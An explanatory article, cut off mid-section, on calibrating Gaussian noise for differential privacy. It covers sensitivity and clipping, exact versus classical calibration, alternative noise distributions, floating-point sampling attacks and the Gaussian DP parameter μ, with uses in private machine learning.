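# Calibrating Gaussian noise for differential privacy, and what the noise costs machine-learning systems

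## What is the Gaussian mechanism and what does it promise?

The Gaussian mechanism is a way to publish the result of a computation on personal data while revealing little about any one person. The data holder computes the result, adds random noise from a normal (Gaussian) distribution, and publishes only the noisy version. The method belongs to differential privacy, a mathematical theory of private data analysis that took shape in 2006, and is the usual source of noise in private machine learning. There the result may be a statistic, a feature vector (the list of numbers that represents an item inside a model), a training gradient (the direction in which an example would push the model's parameters) or a model's answer.

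Noise is needed because even an average can reveal one person's data. Suppose a hospital represents each of its n patients by a vector of d numbers and publishes only the average vector. An attacker who knows every vector except Alice's can multiply the average by n and subtract the known vectors to get hers. This works even with thousands of patients, when each makes up a tiny share of the average.

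That attacker knows an implausible amount, but an attack can succeed with far less knowledge. Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008), in *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*, detected individuals who had contributed less than 0.1% of the DNA in a mixture. The same reasoning works on published averages. An attacker who has a person's genome, some reference data and the frequencies of genetic variants among patients with a disease can tell whether that person was one of the patients. According to Dwork, Smith and colleagues, in *Robust Traceability from Trace Amounts*, this surprised geneticists and led to very restrictive rules on access to such frequencies in studies funded by the US National Institutes of Health and the Wellcome Trust.

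Dwork and colleagues also give a simple version of the attack. The attacker has the published average, the target's vector, and the vector of a random stranger from the same population. Suppose each person's entries are all +1 or −1. The attacker multiplies each person's vector by the average, coordinate by coordinate, and adds up the products. If the target's total exceeds the stranger's by more than a set threshold, the attacker concludes that the target was in the data. This works because a member's own vector is part of the average, which raises the member's total by roughly 1/n per coordinate. That excess is too small to detect in one coordinate, but over d coordinates it grows to about d/n. The random fluctuation in the totals grows only like √d, so the excess becomes detectable once d is well above n². The attack still works when the average is moderately distorted, including by noise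 that someone added for privacy without calculating how much was needed.

### The guarantee

How much noise is enough depends on what the noise should achieve. Differential privacy defines this by comparing two neighbouring datasets, which differ in one record. A record may be a person, a document, a single training example or a stretch of text, and this choice is called the privacy unit. *How to DP-fy ML* (Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes three conventions for "differ": adding or removing a record, blanking it out, and replacing it with another. Replacing a record amounts to removing one and adding another, so a replace-one guarantee is about twice as strong as the others at the same nominal level. Two published guarantees are comparable only if they use the same unit and the same convention.

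A randomised computation M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets x and x′ and every set S of possible outputs,

P[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(x′) ∈ S] + δ.

Let S be any group of outcomes that Alice might fear, such as all the published results that would lead an insurer to turn her down. Including her record can multiply the probability of S by at most e^ε, plus δ. Since x and x′ can swap places, the same limit applies to leaving her out. The factor e^ε is about 1.1 at ε = 0.1, 2.7 at ε = 1 and 22,000 at ε = 10. Leaving δ aside, an attacker who starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that Alice is in the data can end up at most 73% sure at ε = 1. At ε = 10 the attacker could become up to 99.995% sure, so the bound on its own barely limits the attacker's confidence.

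The other parameter, δ, is an allowance for failure. A computation could publish each record outright with probability δ and still satisfy the definition, exposing δn of n people on average. The standard advice, which Ponomareva and colleagues repeat, is therefore to set δ far below 1/n. With Gaussian noise, protection weakens gradually rather than failing all at once, because for any smaller δ the inequality still holds at some larger ε.

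The bound applies regardless of the attacker's side knowledge and computing power, as Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025) note in *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*. They prefer to express it as a single number, μ, which describes the attacker's best trade-off between false alarms and misses.

The definition comes from two 2006 papers. *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, cited here in its updated journal version (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, 2017), gave the inequality without δ, originally under the name "indistinguishability". *Our Data, Ourselves* (Dwork, Kenthapadi and colleagues, 2006) added δ and proved that Gaussian noise meets the relaxed condition. Work from 2003 to 2005 had already used Gaussian noise to protect sums under a somewhat different notion of privacy, and δ was introduced partly to bring those results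 into the new framework.

### Sensitivity and clipping

The amount of noise depends on how far one record can move the result. The sensitivity Δ of a computation f is the largest such movement, as a Euclidean distance, over all pairs of neighbouring datasets:

Δ = max ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖.

If no vector in the hospital's average, f(x) = (v₁ + … + vₙ)/n, is longer than 1, then replacing Alice's vector v₁ with another permitted vector w changes the average by (v₁ − w)/n. Two such vectors are at most 2 apart, and they reach that distance when both have length 1 and point in opposite directions. So the sensitivity Δ is 2/n, or 0.002 for a thousand patients, however many coordinates the vectors have. Because Δ is the maximum over all possible datasets, it does not depend on the patients the hospital actually has. Dwork and colleagues distinguish sensitivity, which is a property of the function, from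 ε, which is a matter of policy.

The calculation assumed that no vector is longer than 1. Real data seldom come with such a limit, and without one the sensitivity of a sum or an average is infinite, because a single record could be arbitrarily large. The data holder can impose a limit by clipping, which scales any vector longer than a chosen length C down to length C without changing its direction and leaves shorter vectors alone. For example, when C is 1, clipping divides a vector of length 5 by 5. After clipping, the sensitivity of the average is 2C/n.

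Clipping can cause error even before any noise is added. Suppose 90 people have the value 1 and 10 people have the value 11, so the true average is 2. With a clipping limit of C = 1, the average becomes 1. This error is a bias, meaning that it is consistently in one direction, and collecting more people of the same kind will not correct it. With C = 11 the bias disappears, but the sensitivity and the noise are eleven times as large. Ponomareva and colleagues call the limit a critical parameter for this reason. No value of C makes both errors small unless the values are already similar in size or the dataset is large enough to make the noise negligible.

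### Adding the noise

With Δ in hand, the mechanism fits on one line, here in the notation of Balle and Wang (2018), in *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy*:

M(x) = f(x) + N(0, σ²I).

The last term is a vector of independent normal draws, one for each coordinate of the result, each with mean zero and standard deviation σ (I is the identity matrix). The noise scale σ is proportional to Δ and rises as ε or δ falls. The next section derives the formula for σ.

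The published value is a draw from a bell curve centred on the true result. For a neighbouring dataset, the curve has the same shape and its centre is at most Δ away. If σ is large compared with Δ, the two curves nearly coincide, and most outputs are about as likely under one as under the other. Far out in the tails, however, the ratio between the curves grows without limit, so it must exceed e^ε somewhere. Gaussian noise therefore cannot provide a guarantee with δ = 0, because a positive δ is needed to allow for these rare outputs.

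Laplace noise, which has heavier tails, can provide privacy with δ = 0. Dwork and colleagues used it in the first of the 2006 papers. But it must be scaled to a different measure of sensitivity, the sum of the absolute changes in all coordinates, which can be much larger than the Euclidean distance for long vectors. For example, a change of Euclidean length 1 spread evenly over 1,024 coordinates has a sum of 32. Because machine learning involves long vectors, practitioners mostly use Gaussian noise and accept a small δ.

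No analysis of the noisy result, by an attacker or anyone else, can weaken the privacy guarantee unless it uses the original data again. This property, called post-processing, follows almost directly from the definition, because any set of final results corresponds to a set of noisy outputs, and the inequality already covers every set of noisy outputs. The data holder can process the result too. Since the noise distribution is public, Balle and Wang apply statistical denoising to the output and recover some accuracy without weakening the guarantee. Further releases from the same data do weaken it, and under the simplest composition rule their ε values add up, as do their δ values.

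### Who adds the noise, and where

So far the hospital has held everyone's raw data and added the noise itself. This is central privacy, and it requires people to trust the data holder. In *Threat Models for Differential Privacy*, an explainer from the US standards agency NIST, Joseph Near and David Darais point out that the guarantee covers only the output. It does not protect the raw records if someone breaks into the server and copies them.

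Under local privacy, each person adds noise to their own record before sending it, so the collector never sees the original. Google and Apple have both gathered usage data this way. The results are much less accurate than under central privacy. In the hospital example, the average has sensitivity 2/n under central privacy, and noise on that scale is added only once. Under local privacy, each patient must hide a whole vector, which has sensitivity 2, and so needs n times as much noise. Averaging over n patients reduces the noise by only a factor of √n, so the local average ends up √n times noisier, or a hundred times noisier for ten thousand patients. NIST gives the example of Apple's count of emoji use, where the results are useful only for the most popular emojis. Cryptographic protocols that add up everyone's contributions without exposing any of them can recover most of the lost accuracy,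 though NIST describes such computation as usually several orders of magnitude slower.

A machine-learning system can add noise at several points, and the choice determines who is protected from whom. Adding noise to a person's feature vector before it leaves their device protects them from everyone who later handles the vector, including the company that runs the model. This is also the hardest place to add noise. *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025), a survey, describes noise on inputs as uncommon because it may distort the data too much for a model to learn anything.

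DP-SGD adds noise to the clipped gradients during training. This protects the people in the training data from anyone who later obtains the model. Post-processing preserves differential privacy, so the protection extends to the finished parameters and every answer the model gives, and the developer can publish the model. The people in the training data still have to trust the developer, who has seen the raw data.

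The operator can also add the noise when the model answers a query. This arrangement, called private prediction, protects the people in the training data from users who can only send queries. The operator must keep the model itself secret and limit the number of answers. Ponomareva and colleagues regard private prediction as the easiest option for accuracy when the answers are few. The noise protects only the training data, so they caution that the answer may still be sensitive if a user submits private data as a query.

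### What the guarantee leaves uncovered

Differential privacy limits only what an attacker can learn about a person because that person's record is in the data. Dwork and colleagues give the example of Alice, whom an attacker knows to be a smoker. A differentially private study finds a strong link between smoking and lung disease, and the attacker concludes that Alice is at high risk. This conclusion may harm her, but the attacker would have reached it whether or not she took part. Studies are meant to produce such findings, and noise heavy enough to hide them would make the study useless.

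The guarantee may not protect information that recurs in many records. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to private synthetic data, gives the example of a bank account number that appears in several of one user's messages. If the privacy unit is a single message, removing one leaves the others in place, and a model may still memorise the number. The guarantee also covers groups of records, but it weakens quickly as the group grows. Ponomareva and colleagues work through a case in which one user contributes 20 examples, each protected with ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻²⁴. For the user as a whole, ε is 40 and δ is about 5 × 10⁻⁶.

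*VaultGemma* (2025), a report on Google's language model of that name, gives ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for a privacy unit of 1,024 tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes. The developers sampled some documents into the training data as many as seven times and counted each repeated sequence as a separate unit. By the same conversion rule, a short document that appeared in seven sequences would be guaranteed only ε = 14 and δ of about 0.0009. That guarantee is weak, but it describes the worst case, and the actual leakage may be far smaller. When the developers prompted the model with the openings of roughly a million training excerpts, they detected no memorised text.

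The obvious remedy is to protect a larger unit. *How to DP-fy Your Data* recommends protecting whole users, or even larger units, whenever possible, but warns that very large units make the guarantee much harder to achieve. Text may have no right size of unit, since *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) argues that language has no universal unit of sensitive information. Its example is a user who mentions a medication to a chatbot. Noise can replace the drug's name with a similar one, so that an attacker can't be confident of the original, but the substitute still reveals a lot about the likely illness. Deleting single words does little better when the rest of the message also suggests the illness.

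## How much noise does a single release need?

The noise scale σ is proportional to the sensitivity Δ, so calibrating the noise means finding the multiple of Δ that meets a given ε and δ. For years the usual method was a short formula that still appears in many papers. It gives more noise than necessary when ε is small, and can give too little to meet the guarantee when ε is large.

### The classical rule

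For ε and δ between 0 and 1, the classical rule is

σ = Δ √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε.

Halving ε doubles the noise. A smaller δ costs much less: going from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁸ raises σ by only 26%.

The argument behind the rule rests on a quantity called the privacy loss. Let p(y) be the probability density of publishing y from dataset x, and p′(y) the density of publishing the same y from a neighbouring dataset x′. The privacy loss of y is

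L = ln( p(y) / p′(y) ).

A loss of zero means y is equally likely either way and gives the attacker no evidence. A loss of ε means y is e^ε times as likely under x. The loss L is random because y is random.

With Gaussian noise, L has a simple distribution. Let D be the distance between f(x) and f(x′), and let Z be the noise vector that the mechanism draws, so that y = f(x) + Z. Putting the formula for the bell curve into the definition gives

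L = D²/2σ² + ⟨Z, f(x) − f(x′)⟩/σ².

The first term is a constant. The second is a weighted sum of independent normal draws, one per coordinate, so it is normal. L therefore follows a normal distribution with mean D²/2σ² and variance D²/σ², which is twice the mean. For a given σ, this distribution depends only on the distance D, not on the number of coordinates.

Outputs with a loss below ε satisfy the privacy inequality without any help from δ. If all the other outputs together have probability at most δ, the mechanism is therefore (ε, δ)-differentially private. For the worst pair of neighbours, where D = Δ, the probability of a loss of ε or more equals the chance that a standard normal draw exceeds

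t = εσ/Δ − Δ/2σ.

That chance shrinks roughly like e^(−t²/2), so t must be about √(2 ln(1/δ)). Dropping the small term Δ/2σ and solving for σ gives the classical rule without its constant 1.25. The constant makes up for the approximations as long as ε is below 1.

### Where the rule breaks down

Balle and Wang identified two failures. The first is that the classical σ grows without limit as ε approaches 0, although a finite amount of noise is enough. At ε = 0, the definition requires only that the probability of any set of outputs differ by at most δ between neighbours. This difference is at most Δ/(2σ) for two bell curves whose centres are Δ apart, so σ = Δ/(2δ) already gives (0, δ)-differential privacy.

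The tail argument cannot prove this result. It requires the probability of a loss above ε to stay below δ, but the mean of L is positive, so L exceeds zero more than half the time however large σ is. The argument therefore fails at ε = 0 for any δ under one half.

The second failure is more dangerous, because the classical formula gives too little noise. Balle and Wang proved that at large ε, and for any δ of practical interest, σ must be at least Δ/√(2ε). With less noise, the mean privacy loss, Δ²/(2σ²), would exceed ε, and so would the privacy loss for more than half of all outputs. The required noise therefore falls no faster than 1/√ε, while the classical formula falls like 1/ε and eventually gives too small a value. The formula was proved only for ε below 1, but users can still enter larger values and get a result. At ε = 10 and δ = 10⁻⁵, it gives σ = 0.48Δ. The true δ at that noise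 level is about 2.3 × 10⁻⁵, more than twice the target.

### The exact condition

Both failures disappear if the calculation keeps the part of the definition that the tail argument leaves out. The definition compares P[M(x) ∈ S] with e^ε · P[M(x′) ∈ S] for every set S of outputs. For a given pair of neighbours, the first quantity exceeds the second by the most when S contains all outputs y with p(y) ≥ e^ε p′(y), which are the outputs with a loss of at least ε, and no others. Removing any of these outputs or adding others cannot increase the difference, so if the definition holds for this set, it holds for every S.

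The tail argument bounds the probability of this set under x and ignores its probability under x′. Keeping both gives a condition that is necessary as well as sufficient:

P[L ≥ ε] − e^ε · P[L′ ≤ −ε] ≤ δ,

where L′ is the privacy loss with the two datasets swapped. The second probability refers to the same outputs as the first, because an output that is at least e^ε times likelier under x is at most e^(−ε) times as likely under x′.

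For Gaussian noise L and L′ have the same normal distribution, so the standard normal distribution function Φ gives both probabilities. The left side increases with D, which means that the worst pair of neighbours is one at the full distance Δ. The result is that Gaussian noise of scale σ gives (ε, δ)-differential privacy if and only if

Φ(Δ/2σ − εσ/Δ) − e^ε Φ(−Δ/2σ − εσ/Δ) ≤ δ.

A computer can quickly solve this for σ numerically, although no formula gives the answer. The left side falls steadily as σ grows, so a program can double a trial value until the condition holds, then repeatedly halve the interval that contains the smallest σ that meets it. Balle and Wang call the mechanism that uses this σ the analytic Gaussian mechanism. Their algorithm rewrites the condition to avoid numerical trouble near σ = Δ/√(2ε), where the argument of the first Φ changes sign, before searching to an accuracy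 of 10⁻¹².

For Δ = 1, ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the classical rule gives √(2 ln 125,000)/0.5 = 9.69. The search ends at 7.03, where the first term is about 2.87 × 10⁻⁴, the second is about 2.77 × 10⁻⁴, and their difference is 10⁻⁵. In the hospital example, where the average of a thousand vectors has sensitivity 0.002, this reduces the noise per coordinate from 0.019 to 0.014.

Computing the tail probability exactly, rather than bounding it, lowers σ from 9.69 to 8.65, and including the second term lowers it to 7.03. A data holder who used the classical value would get a true δ of about 1.6 × 10⁻⁸, some 600 times smaller than the target, but the noise would have 1.9 times the variance it has at σ = 7.03.

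The same calculation for other values of ε, again with Δ = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, gives:

| ε | Classical σ | Exact σ | Classical variance ÷ exact variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 484 | 244 | 3.9 |
| 0.5 | 9.69 | 7.03 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 4.84 | 3.73 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 0.48 (too little) | 0.50 | 0.94 |

In their own comparison, Balle and Wang found that the exact calibration cut the noise variance by a factor of at least 1.4 near ε = 1, with larger reductions for larger δ, and by orders of magnitude as ε approached 0. The exact calibration still meets the privacy target, so there is no good reason to use the classical rule for a single release. No smaller amount of Gaussian noise meets the target, though denoising afterwards can still bring the published value closer to the truth.

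### Better noise for a single number

For a single number, several other distributions meet the target with less noise than the Gaussian. In the example above, Laplace noise has a standard deviation of √2 · Δ/ε = 2.83, compared with 7.03 for the exact Gaussian, and it gives a stronger guarantee because δ = 0.

The reason is how fast each density falls. A step of Δ away from the centre may reduce the density by a factor of at most e^ε, and noise whose density falls more slowly is more spread out than it needs to be. Laplace density falls by exactly e^ε at every step. Gaussian density falls much too slowly near the centre and too fast in the tails. In the example, the permitted factor is 1.65, but the first step reduces the Gaussian density by a factor of only 1.01. The Gaussian reaches the permitted rate about 24 units from the centre, or 3.4 standard deviations, where few draws land.

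Geng, Ding and colleagues (2018), in *Privacy and Utility Tradeoff in Approximate Differential Privacy*, used this observation to design the truncated Laplace mechanism. Its density falls at the Laplace rate out to a cut-off

A = (Δ/ε) ln(1 + (e^ε − 1)/2δ)

and is zero beyond it. The cut-off leaves a probability of exactly δ in the last stretch of length Δ, so the design spends the whole allowance for failure on removing the tails. The truncated noise had a smaller average size and a smaller variance than the exact Gaussian at every setting they plotted, with ε from 10⁻⁴ to 10 and δ from 10⁻⁶ to 0.1.

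Geng and colleagues also proved lower bounds showing that little further improvement is possible when ε and δ are small. At ε = 0.5 and a very small δ, any data-independent noise that meets this guarantee must have an average size at least 77% of theirs.

Most of this gain over the Gaussian comes from the Laplace shape, and very little from the truncation. In the example, the cut-off is at 20.8, and removing everything beyond it reduces the variance by only 0.2%. Truncation helps a lot when δ is comparable to ε. As the two shrink together, the average size of the noise falls to 19% of the average for ordinary Laplace noise. But the usual advice is to keep δ far below 1/n, and at such values a data holder could use ordinary Laplace noise instead.

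Truncation also makes some outputs possible under one dataset and impossible under its neighbour, because the noise has a hard limit. An attacker who sees one of these outputs knows for certain which of the two datasets produced it. The privacy guarantee still holds because this happens with probability at most δ, but Geng and colleagues suggest adding a very light tail beyond the cut-off to prevent it.

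At larger ε, a mixture of Gaussians does better. Liu, Selvi and Wiesemann (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, use several narrow Gaussians of equal width, centred at 0, ±Δ, ±2Δ and so on. Each step away from the centre multiplies a component's weight by e^(−ε). If one person's record changes the true answer by Δ, the peaks of the two output distributions line up, and their heights differ by a factor of about e^ε, which the definition allows. At large ε nearly all the weight is in the central peak, so the noise is usually tiny.

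In 142 of 150 combinations of ε and δ, the mixture's noise had a smaller average size than the exact Gaussian's. The mean reduction was 54% and the median 62%. At δ = 10⁻⁵, the reduction was 36% at ε = 0.5, 68% at ε = 1 and 98% at ε = 10. Liu and colleagues also compared the mixture with the best of five non-Gaussian designs, including the truncated Laplace. At the same δ, the best design's noise was 44% smaller than the mixture's at ε = 0.5, the two were about equal at ε = 1, and the mixture's noise was 93% smaller at ε = 10. They argue that large values of ε matter because many deployed systems use them.

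These savings apply to a single release of one number. Liu and colleagues note the restriction to one dimension and say that the best noise shape in higher dimensions is unknown. They also show that, as with a Gaussian, each release adds Δ²/2σ² to a standard measure of total privacy loss. But σ here is the width of one component, and the mixture meets a single-release target by using narrower components than the exact Gaussian. By this bound, the components would have to be as wide as a plain Gaussian to match its total over many releases. The mixture would then have more variance than the Gaussian, because its components also have different centres.

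### Why machine learning keeps the Gaussian

Laplace noise has the lower variance when the example releases a single number, but machine-learning systems usually release vectors, and Gaussian noise soon has the lower variance as they get longer. The scale of Laplace noise depends on the sum of absolute changes, which can reach √d for d coordinates when the Euclidean sensitivity is 1. In that case, the example's Laplace variance per coordinate is 8d, while the Gaussian variance stays at 49.4. The Gaussian variance is therefore lower from seven coordinates upwards, and at 1,024 coordinates the Laplace noise has a standard deviation about 13 times as large.

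Part of that gap comes from requiring δ = 0 for Laplace noise. *Count on Your Elders* (2024) shows that if a positive δ is acceptable, Laplace noise scaled to the Euclidean sensitivity can replace Gaussian noise with a limited loss of accuracy. Laplace noise scaled this way gives a weak guarantee at δ = 0 unless the sum of absolute changes is small.

A deeper reason to prefer Gaussian noise applies in high dimension, when one person's record changes many coordinates slightly. The total privacy loss is then a sum of many small, nearly independent contributions, so by the central limit theorem it is close to normal whatever noise was added. Its size depends on how much each noisy coordinate reveals about a small shift, and among all distributions with a given variance, the normal reveals the least. Laplace noise needs about twice the variance to hide the same shift.

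Dong, Su and Zhang made this precise in *A Central Limit Theorem for Differentially Private Query Answering* (2021). They showed that a large class of noise distributions behaves like the Gaussian mechanism in high dimension, and that the Gaussian has the best trade-off between privacy and accuracy within that class. But as *High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Differentially Private PCA* (2025) points out, their theorem covers only most of the directions in which a record could move the result. The share of directions it misses shrinks to zero as the dimension grows, but differential privacy has to hold for every possible change, so the theorem does not quite prove that the Gaussian is the best choice.

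*Asymptotic Optimality of the High-Dimensional Gaussian Mechanism and Improved Low-Dimensional Mechanisms* (2026) compares noise distributions under the (ε, δ) definition itself. As the dimension grows, with ε and sensitivity fixed and δ sufficiently small, no additive noise with the same mean squared error can achieve a smaller δ than Gaussian noise. The argument relies partly on a numerical check of a property of the Gaussian privacy curve. The result does not cover short vectors, for which better noise exists.

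One such alternative, for vectors with few coordinates, draws a noise vector z with random direction and length from a density proportional to exp(−‖z‖/s), where s is a scale. In *Approximate Differential Privacy of the ℓ₂ Mechanism*, Joseph, Kulesza and Yu (2025) worked out how to calibrate it for a positive δ and found lower error than with either Laplace or exact Gaussian noise across a range of privacy settings. Even with the simplest calibration, s = Δ/ε, which gives δ = 0, the total squared error for seven coordinates at ε = 1 is 56, against 97 for the exact Gaussian at δ = 10⁻⁵. The mechanism's error approaches the Gaussian's as the number of coordinates grows.

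Changing the shape of the bell curve helps even less in training. Generalised Gaussian noise has a density proportional to exp(−|x/b|^β), which is Laplace noise at β = 1 and Gaussian noise at β = 2. In *Beyond Laplace and Gaussian*, Rinberg, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tried β from 1 to 2 in DP-SGD and from 1 to 4 in PATE, where models trained on separate parts of the data vote on labels and noise is added to the vote counts. The shape had only a small effect on accuracy, and β = 2 did at least as well as the other values. The result does not cover values outside these ranges, for which their accounting method was too slow, or noise with several peaks, such as the mixtures.

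For single releases, Zhang, Ould Haye and Zhao (2026), in *Scale Analysis and Shape Selection for the Generalized Gaussian Mechanism*, tuned the shape of the noise to each privacy target and often reduced the variance by 5% to 20% compared with the best of Laplace, Gaussian and uniform noise. But their experiments used unusually large values of δ, between 0.001 and 0.1, and the gain shrinks as δ falls. For one number at ε = 1, it was 7.1% at δ = 0.1, 3.4% at δ = 0.01 and 0.4% at δ = 0.001. They also proved that the best shape approaches the Laplace as δ goes to 0. Tuning is therefore unlikely to reduce the variance much at the values of δ that practitioners normally choose.

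Zhang and colleagues also proved that, for vectors of two or more coordinates, the Gaussian is the only member of this family whose privacy guarantee depends on nothing but the Euclidean length of the change. With any other member, two changes of the same length can give different guarantees, depending on how each is spread over the coordinates. This favours the Gaussian for DP-SGD, which clips gradients by their Euclidean length and so controls only that length.

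The exact condition also helps with composition. The privacy loss of each Gaussian release is normal, so the total over several independent releases is normal too, and the same condition applies with a larger Δ. Training runs with thousands of steps depend on this kind of accounting, which a later section describes. The savings on a single release don't automatically carry over to such runs, as the mixtures show.

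The Gaussian's light tails also help. In a vector of a million coordinates, Laplace noise would usually include about 850 values more than five standard deviations from zero, while Gaussian noise of the same variance would usually include one or none. Liu and colleagues list light tails, composition and unlimited range among the reasons large deployments still use the Gaussian. Its unlimited range rules out the revealing outputs that truncated noise can produce.

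### Sampling the noise on a real computer

All these guarantees assume continuous noise, but a computer stores numbers with limited precision, so a sampler can return only certain values, with gaps between them. Adding the true answer shifts these gaps, so their positions can differ between neighbouring datasets. If a published value is possible for one dataset but falls in a gap for its neighbour, it reveals which of the two was used, however large σ is. Ilya Mironov demonstrated this attack on Laplace noise in 2012, and *Are We There Yet?* (2021) showed that common ways of sampling Gaussian noise are also vulnerable.

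Software libraries have added protections, such as the "secure mode" of Opacus, a library for private training. But Kalinin and Pagh (2026), in *Dithered Gaussian Mechanism for Randomness-Efficient Differential Privacy*, regard this mode as a heuristic rather than a formal guarantee, because the theory assumes continuous noise and the computer still has finite precision.

A cleaner solution is to use only whole numbers. The discrete Gaussian, which Canonne, Kamath and Steinke proposed in 2020, draws an integer z with probability proportional to exp(−z²/2σ²). The mechanism adds this noise to integer data, so the output has no fractional digits that could leak information.

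Gradients are not integers, however, so the data holder must first round them to a grid with spacing h. Rounding up or down at random avoids bias, but it can raise the sensitivity from Δ to Δ + h√d. For a million coordinates and Δ = 1, a spacing of 0.001 could double the sensitivity. A finer grid avoids that but needs more random bits for every draw. The privacy analysis of the continuous Gaussian also doesn't automatically apply to the discrete one. According to Kalinin and Pagh, no tight analysis yet exists for the discrete Gaussian when each step uses a random subset of the data, as in DP-SGD.

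Kalinin and Pagh's dithered Gaussian mechanism rounds after adding noise rather than before. Conceptually, it adds ordinary Gaussian noise and then rounds each coordinate to a grid with spacing ξ, shifted by a random amount called the dither. Rounding is post-processing, so the exact condition and every existing analysis of the Gaussian mechanism still apply. The shift prevents bias and can be public.

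A program that drew continuous noise and then rounded would bring the original problem back, so the mechanism samples the rounded result directly. Each grid point's probability is the area under the bell curve between the midpoints on either side of it, a difference of two values of Φ. When a draw falls too close to a boundary for ordinary arithmetic to be reliable, the program switches to higher precision for that coordinate.

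The loss of accuracy is small. The error has the same distribution as Gaussian noise plus a uniform draw between −ξ/2 and ξ/2, so its variance is σ² + ξ²/12. A coarse grid with ξ = σ increases the variance by only about 8%. At that spacing, each coordinate in theory needs fewer than three private random bits on average, whatever the value of σ.

The number of bits matters because the noise must be unpredictable as well as correctly distributed. An attacker who can reproduce the random number generator's output can subtract the noise. Cryptographic generators prevent this but are slower. Kalinin and Pagh report that training VaultGemma took quadrillions of Gaussian draws and petabytes of random data.

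They tested the mechanism by training a small image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of labelled pictures, and by fine-tuning the language model BERT on film reviews. Accuracy closely matched that of ordinary Gaussian noise for ε from 0.5 to 8 and δ = 10⁻⁵. With cryptographic randomness and batches of 512 examples, training took 3% to 7% longer than with the ordinary, insecure sampler. The discrete Gaussian added about 45% to training time for the image classifier and 320% for BERT, and it also lost more accuracy. Smaller batches would probably increase the overhead, because generating noise would take up a larger share of training time.

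Dithered noise is hard to split into shares that many devices could add separately, so it is hard to combine with the cryptographic protocols for summing people's contributions. Its sampler, like the others in the comparison, is also still vulnerable to timing attacks, which exploit how long a computation takes.

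## What does the parameter μ mean, and how is its value chosen?

The exact condition converts a target ε and δ into a noise scale, but it doesn't determine what the target should be. Choosing a target is easier when it describes what an attacker could do. Gaussian differential privacy, which Dong, Roth and Su introduced in *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019), replaces ε and δ with a single number, μ, that measures how well an attacker can guess whether a person's record was in the data.

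### A guessing game

Suppose an attacker sees the published output, knows every record in the dataset except Alice's, and must decide whether Alice's record was used. A false positive means answering yes when the record was not used, and a false negative means answering no when it was. An attacker who always answers no has no false positives but makes a false negative whenever the record was used, and any other strategy trades one error against the other.

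For each false-positive rate α, the trade-off curve gives the lowest false-negative rate the attacker can achieve with any strategy. If the output reveals nothing, the attacker can only guess at random, and the curve is the straight line 1 − α. The further the curve falls below that line, the weaker the privacy.

Gaussian differential privacy compares this game with a simpler one. The attacker sees one number, drawn from either N(0,1) or N(μ,1), and must say which. Larger numbers favour N(μ,1), so the best strategy is to say "N(μ,1)" whenever the number exceeds some threshold c. The false-positive rate is the chance that a draw from N(0,1) exceeds c, so a rate of α requires c = Φ⁻¹(1 − α), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The false-negative rate is the chance that a draw from N(μ,1) falls below c, which is Φ(c − μ). The trade-off curve is therefore

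G_μ(α) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − μ).

A computation is μ-GDP if its own trade-off curve never falls below G_μ for any pair of neighbouring datasets.

The Gaussian mechanism fits this definition exactly. The attacker has to tell apart two bell curves of width σ, and only the direction that joins their centres helps, because the noise looks the same under both datasets in every other direction. Measured in units of σ, the centres are at most Δ/σ apart, so

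μ = Δ/σ.

No smaller μ would be valid, because two neighbouring datasets whose true answers differ by the full Δ give exactly the curve G_μ. The earlier example, with Δ = 1 and σ = 7.03, has μ = 1/7.03 ≈ 0.14, and doubling σ would halve μ.

Dong and colleagues proved that a μ-GDP computation is kμ-GDP for any group of k records. If μ is 0.2 for a single record, it is 1 for a person who contributed five. Repeated releases raise μ more slowly, as the next section explains.

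### Converting between μ and (ε, δ)

A computation is μ-GDP if and only if it is (ε, δ(ε))-differentially private for every ε ≥ 0, where

δ(ε) = Φ(μ/2 − ε/μ) − e^ε Φ(−μ/2 − ε/μ).

This is Balle and Wang's exact condition with μ in place of Δ/σ. Each value of μ gives a curve of (ε, δ) pairs. Someone who needs a single pair picks δ and solves for ε numerically.

At μ = 1, the noise scale equals the sensitivity. At a 1% false-positive rate, the threshold c is 2.33, and a draw from N(1,1) exceeds it 9.2% of the time. An attacker who misidentifies 1% of non-members as members can therefore correctly identify at most 9.2% of members. The same noise gives ε = 4.4 at δ = 10⁻⁵ and ε = 5.8 at δ = 10⁻⁸. The table gives other values, from calculations by Gomez and colleagues and by Kulynych and Honkela (2026), in *On Choosing the μ Parameter in Gaussian Differential Privacy*.

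| μ | ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ | ε at δ = 10⁻⁸ | Most members caught at 1% false positives | Most members caught at 10% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 1.3% | 11.9% |
| 0.25 | 0.93 | 1.3 | 1.9% | 15.1% |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 3.4% | 21.7% |
| 1 | 4.4 | 5.8 | 9.2% | 38.9% |
| 1.5 | 7.1 | 9.1 | 20.4% | 58.7% |
| 2 | 10 | 13 | 37.2% | 76.4% |

Gomez and colleagues note that these limits apply to attempts to single someone out, infer an attribute or reconstruct a record, as well as to membership inference. At μ = 1, an attempt that would succeed 1% of the time without the output can succeed at most 9.2% of the time with it.

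An attacker who finds only a few members can still be confident about them. Suppose members and non-members are equally common. By Kulynych and Honkela's figures, an attacker at μ = 1 who tries to find only 1% of the members can be right about 95.8% of the people they label as members. At μ = 0.25, the figure is 66.7%.

### Why one pair can mislead

A single (ε, δ) pair also implies a trade-off curve, made of straight lines:

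f(α) = max{0, 1 − δ − e^ε α, e^(−ε)(1 − δ − α)}.

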